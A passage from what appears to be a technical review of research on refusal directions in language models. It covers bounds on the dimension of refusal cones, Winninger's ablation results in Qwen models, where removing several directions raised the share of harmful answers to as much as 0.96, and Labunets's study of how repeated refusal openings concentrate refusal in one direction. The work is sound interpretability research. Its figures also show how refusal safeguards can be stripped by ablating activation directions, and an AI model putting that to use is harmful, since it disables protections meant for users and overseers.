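$$Nc \le \tfrac14\lVert\hat w+\hat\delta\rVert^2 = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{1+c}{2c}.$$

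For five dimensions, $10c \le 1+c$, so $c$ can be at most 1/9. The example reaches this limit because both vectors have length 3 and their inner product is 1. The bound equals the largest ratio that Tanyel and Ayvaz derived for patching one direction instead of the whole activation.

If each ablation only has to remove half of the difference, the same argument gives $N \le (1+c)/c$, and larger cones become possible.

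| Dimensions of the cone | Largest cosine if each ablation removes the whole difference | Largest cosine if each removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 (70.5°) | 1 (0°) |
| 3 | 1/5 (78.5°) | 1/2 (60°) |
| 4 | 1/7 (81.8°) | 1/3 (70.5°) |
| 5 | 1/9 (83.6°) | 1/4 (75.5°) |

A researcher can test for a single linear read-out by estimating the cosine $c$ from the gradients of the model's refusal and comparing the size of the cone with the bound. A cone with more dimensions than the bound allows rules out a single linear read-out. Wollschläger and colleagues do not report $c$ for refusal. The bound would allow three dimensions at the median angle of 79.7° that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured on other tasks, and two at the cosine of 0.33 that Gao and colleagues found for multiple-choice letters. If refusal is similar, a five-dimensional cone would need either several read-out directions or ablations that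 remove only part of the difference.

However, the bound assumes that ablation works by closing the gap between the classes. Setting a component to zero can also lower the read-out of harmful and harmless prompts together. If all that matters is that the read-out of harmful prompts falls by $R$, the same proof gives

$$N \le \frac{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert\,(1+c')}{2R},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean harmful activation and $c'$ is its cosine with $w$. Activations can be much longer than the gap between the classes, so this limit can be much higher. Ablating to the harmless average, as described earlier, would avoid this problem.

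The effect of ablating several directions together is ambiguous in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their representationally independent directions together. The effect on refusal grew with each added direction and, with four or more, exceeded the effect of ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers produced no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of separate mechanisms. But in the six-coordinate example, ablating $j$ of the five axes together leaves a read-out difference of $1-j$, so the effect also grows with each direction even though there is only one read-out. The gradients would reveal the single read-out in that example, because they are all parallel to $w$.

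### Winninger's counts in Qwen models

Winninger compared the effect of ablating one, three and five eigenvectors from the Recursive Feature Machine. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then answered with harmful content.

| Model | No intervention | Difference of means | 1 eigenvector | 3 eigenvectors | 5 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
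| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

He concludes that one direction is enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. The 8B result is the clearest, since going from one eigenvector to three raised the share from 0.20 to 0.62. One direction is arguably not enough in the 4B model, where one eigenvector reached 0.52 and five reached 0.92. In the 14B model, five eigenvectors had little effect, so the experiment gives no estimate of the dimension there.

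The count also changes with the method. In Qwen3 8B, ablating one, three and five directions from a concept cone gave 0.23, 0.28 and 0.34. Differences of means for separate topics gave 0.02, 0.22 and 0.37. All three methods gained from extra directions, but only the Recursive Feature Machine exceeded 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore give a count of three dimensions with the Recursive Feature Machine and more than five with the other two methods.

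As a control, Winninger ablated random directions. In the 8B and 14B models, ablating up to ten of them did not change the refusal rate. In the 1.7B model, it raised the share of harmful answers from 0.22 to 0.45, so part of the effect there is probably general disruption. The control is weak for the larger models, because ten random directions cover only a tiny fraction of several thousand dimensions. Winninger's eigenvectors come from a space of at most 11 dimensions. Ablating five random directions from that space would remove on average 5/11, or 45 per cent, of the read-out difference within it, and would test whether the later eigenvectors are better than arbitrary directions there.

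Adding the later eigenvectors gave different results from ablating them. On harmless requests to Qwen3 8B, adding the first eigenvector induced refusal. The second did so for some requests but soon made the output nonsensical. The third and fourth had hardly any effect, and the fifth had none. If refusal had a linear read-out, adding a direction to harmless prompts would restore exactly what ablating it removes, provided the added amount equalled the gap between the classes along that direction. The asymmetry suggests that the response is nonlinear, that the added amounts were smaller than this gap, or that ablation works partly by disrupting the model. Winninger says that an implementation error could also explain it. He also reports no clear relation between the size of an eigenvalue and the effect of its eigenvector, which is another reason not to choose the dimension from eigenvalues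 alone.

He doubts the measurement most. Counting refusal phrases doesn't work for Qwen3, which starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse. He therefore used two language models as judges, one strict and one lenient, and checked samples by hand. The judges agreed on 84 per cent of replies, neither was clearly better, and changing a judge's instructions could change its scores. They had particular trouble with replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful. Such disagreements could easily explain the rise from 0.62 to 0.73, but they would not easily explain the larger rise from 0.20 to 0.62.

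The two studies of steering by dimension also used different criteria for success. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* counts any coherent reply that doesn't refuse, while Winninger also requires harmful content. The first criterion is easier to meet, so control can level off at a lower dimension. Reasoning, as well as model size, could explain the 8B result. Qwen3 models reason before they answer, and Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi had earlier found that ablating a single direction is less reliable in reasoning models. The difference of means reached 0.65 in Qwen2.5 7B, which is almost as large as Qwen3 8B but does not reason first.

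### Why refusal might be concentrated

Harmful requests cover many topics, so it is surprising that a single direction influences refusal so strongly. Labunets proposes that this happens because many refusals in the training data begin with the same words. He tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model with released checkpoints from earlier stages of training. Before any chat training, the model refused few requests, and ablating the difference-of-means direction had a negligible effect on those refusals. After supervised training on example replies, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, and ablating the direction had a clear effect. The direction changed little in later stages, but ablating it had a larger effect.

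The gradient of the training loss given earlier subtracts the output weight vector of the refusal's first token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every gradient subtracts the same vector, so training pushes the activations for different requests in similar directions.

Labunets again uses the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest. Consider a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, with a 1 marking the first token of each refusal. Its squared singular values are the numbers of times each token occurs, so

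$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{\text{count of the commonest first token}}.$$

This measure is the reciprocal of the most common opening's share of the refusals. It is 1 if 80 refusals all begin with "I", and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings. If 60 of the 80 begin with "I", it is only 1.33, however varied the other 20 are. Reducing the share of the most common opening therefore matters more for this measure than adding rare ones.

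Whether this variety carries over to the activations is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from Labunets's measurements. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can change its stable rank by a factor of up to $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the invertible matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. For a map that Labunets fitted between the gradients at two layers, $\kappa$ was about 15, so the stable rank could change by a factor of more than 200, and the bound is almost useless for prediction.

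He first compared two matrices for several sets of 60 prompts. One contained the activation on each harmful prompt minus the mean activation on harmless prompts, and the other contained the change in each activation after a small training step towards a refusal. Both had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the difference of means, and steps towards random English words or non-refusing replies moved them the opposite way. The two matrices' subspaces overlapped only partly, especially at layer 7, where he measured the refusal direction.

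The first matrix has a low stable rank partly by construction, because every row contains the mean shift $\delta$. If $\Sigma_1$ is the covariance of the harmful activations, the stable rank is at most $1+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so it is low whenever the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread within the harmful class. Stable rank also gives little weight to weaker directions. Squared singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.4, although the matrix has rank 5. Labunets warns that stable rank measures neither causal influence nor the intrinsic dimension of refusal.

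The next experiment kept the model fixed and varied the prompts. Labunets selected nine sets of 80 harmful requests, and the number of different first tokens among the recorded refusals ranged from 1 to 16 per set. In the middle and late layers, the stable rank of the activation differences rose with the number of first tokens. Ablating the difference of means had a somewhat smaller effect on refusal in the sets with a higher stable rank. But requests with different recorded refusals may also differ in topic, which alone could raise the stable rank. The model's own replies were also much less varied than the recorded ones.

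A fine-tuning experiment removed this confound. Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common first tokens, trained a separate copy of the model on each version, and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each one's refusal rate reached 0.6. More varied first tokens gave a higher stable rank and made refusal less dependent on a single direction. The largest drop in refusal rate that ablation caused at any point in training was 0.55 with 8 first tokens and 0.375 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

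These results support a link between repeated openings and a concentrated refusal direction, but only in one small model. The direction for each set of prompts was tested on that same set, so the results don't show how well it would transfer to new prompts. A higher stable rank might also reflect more ways of phrasing a refusal, with the decision to refuse still depending on one direction. A study could test this by fine-tuning models on varied openings and then taking gradients of a refusal score that covers all the openings at once. Those gradients would span more dimensions if the decision itself had become more spread out.
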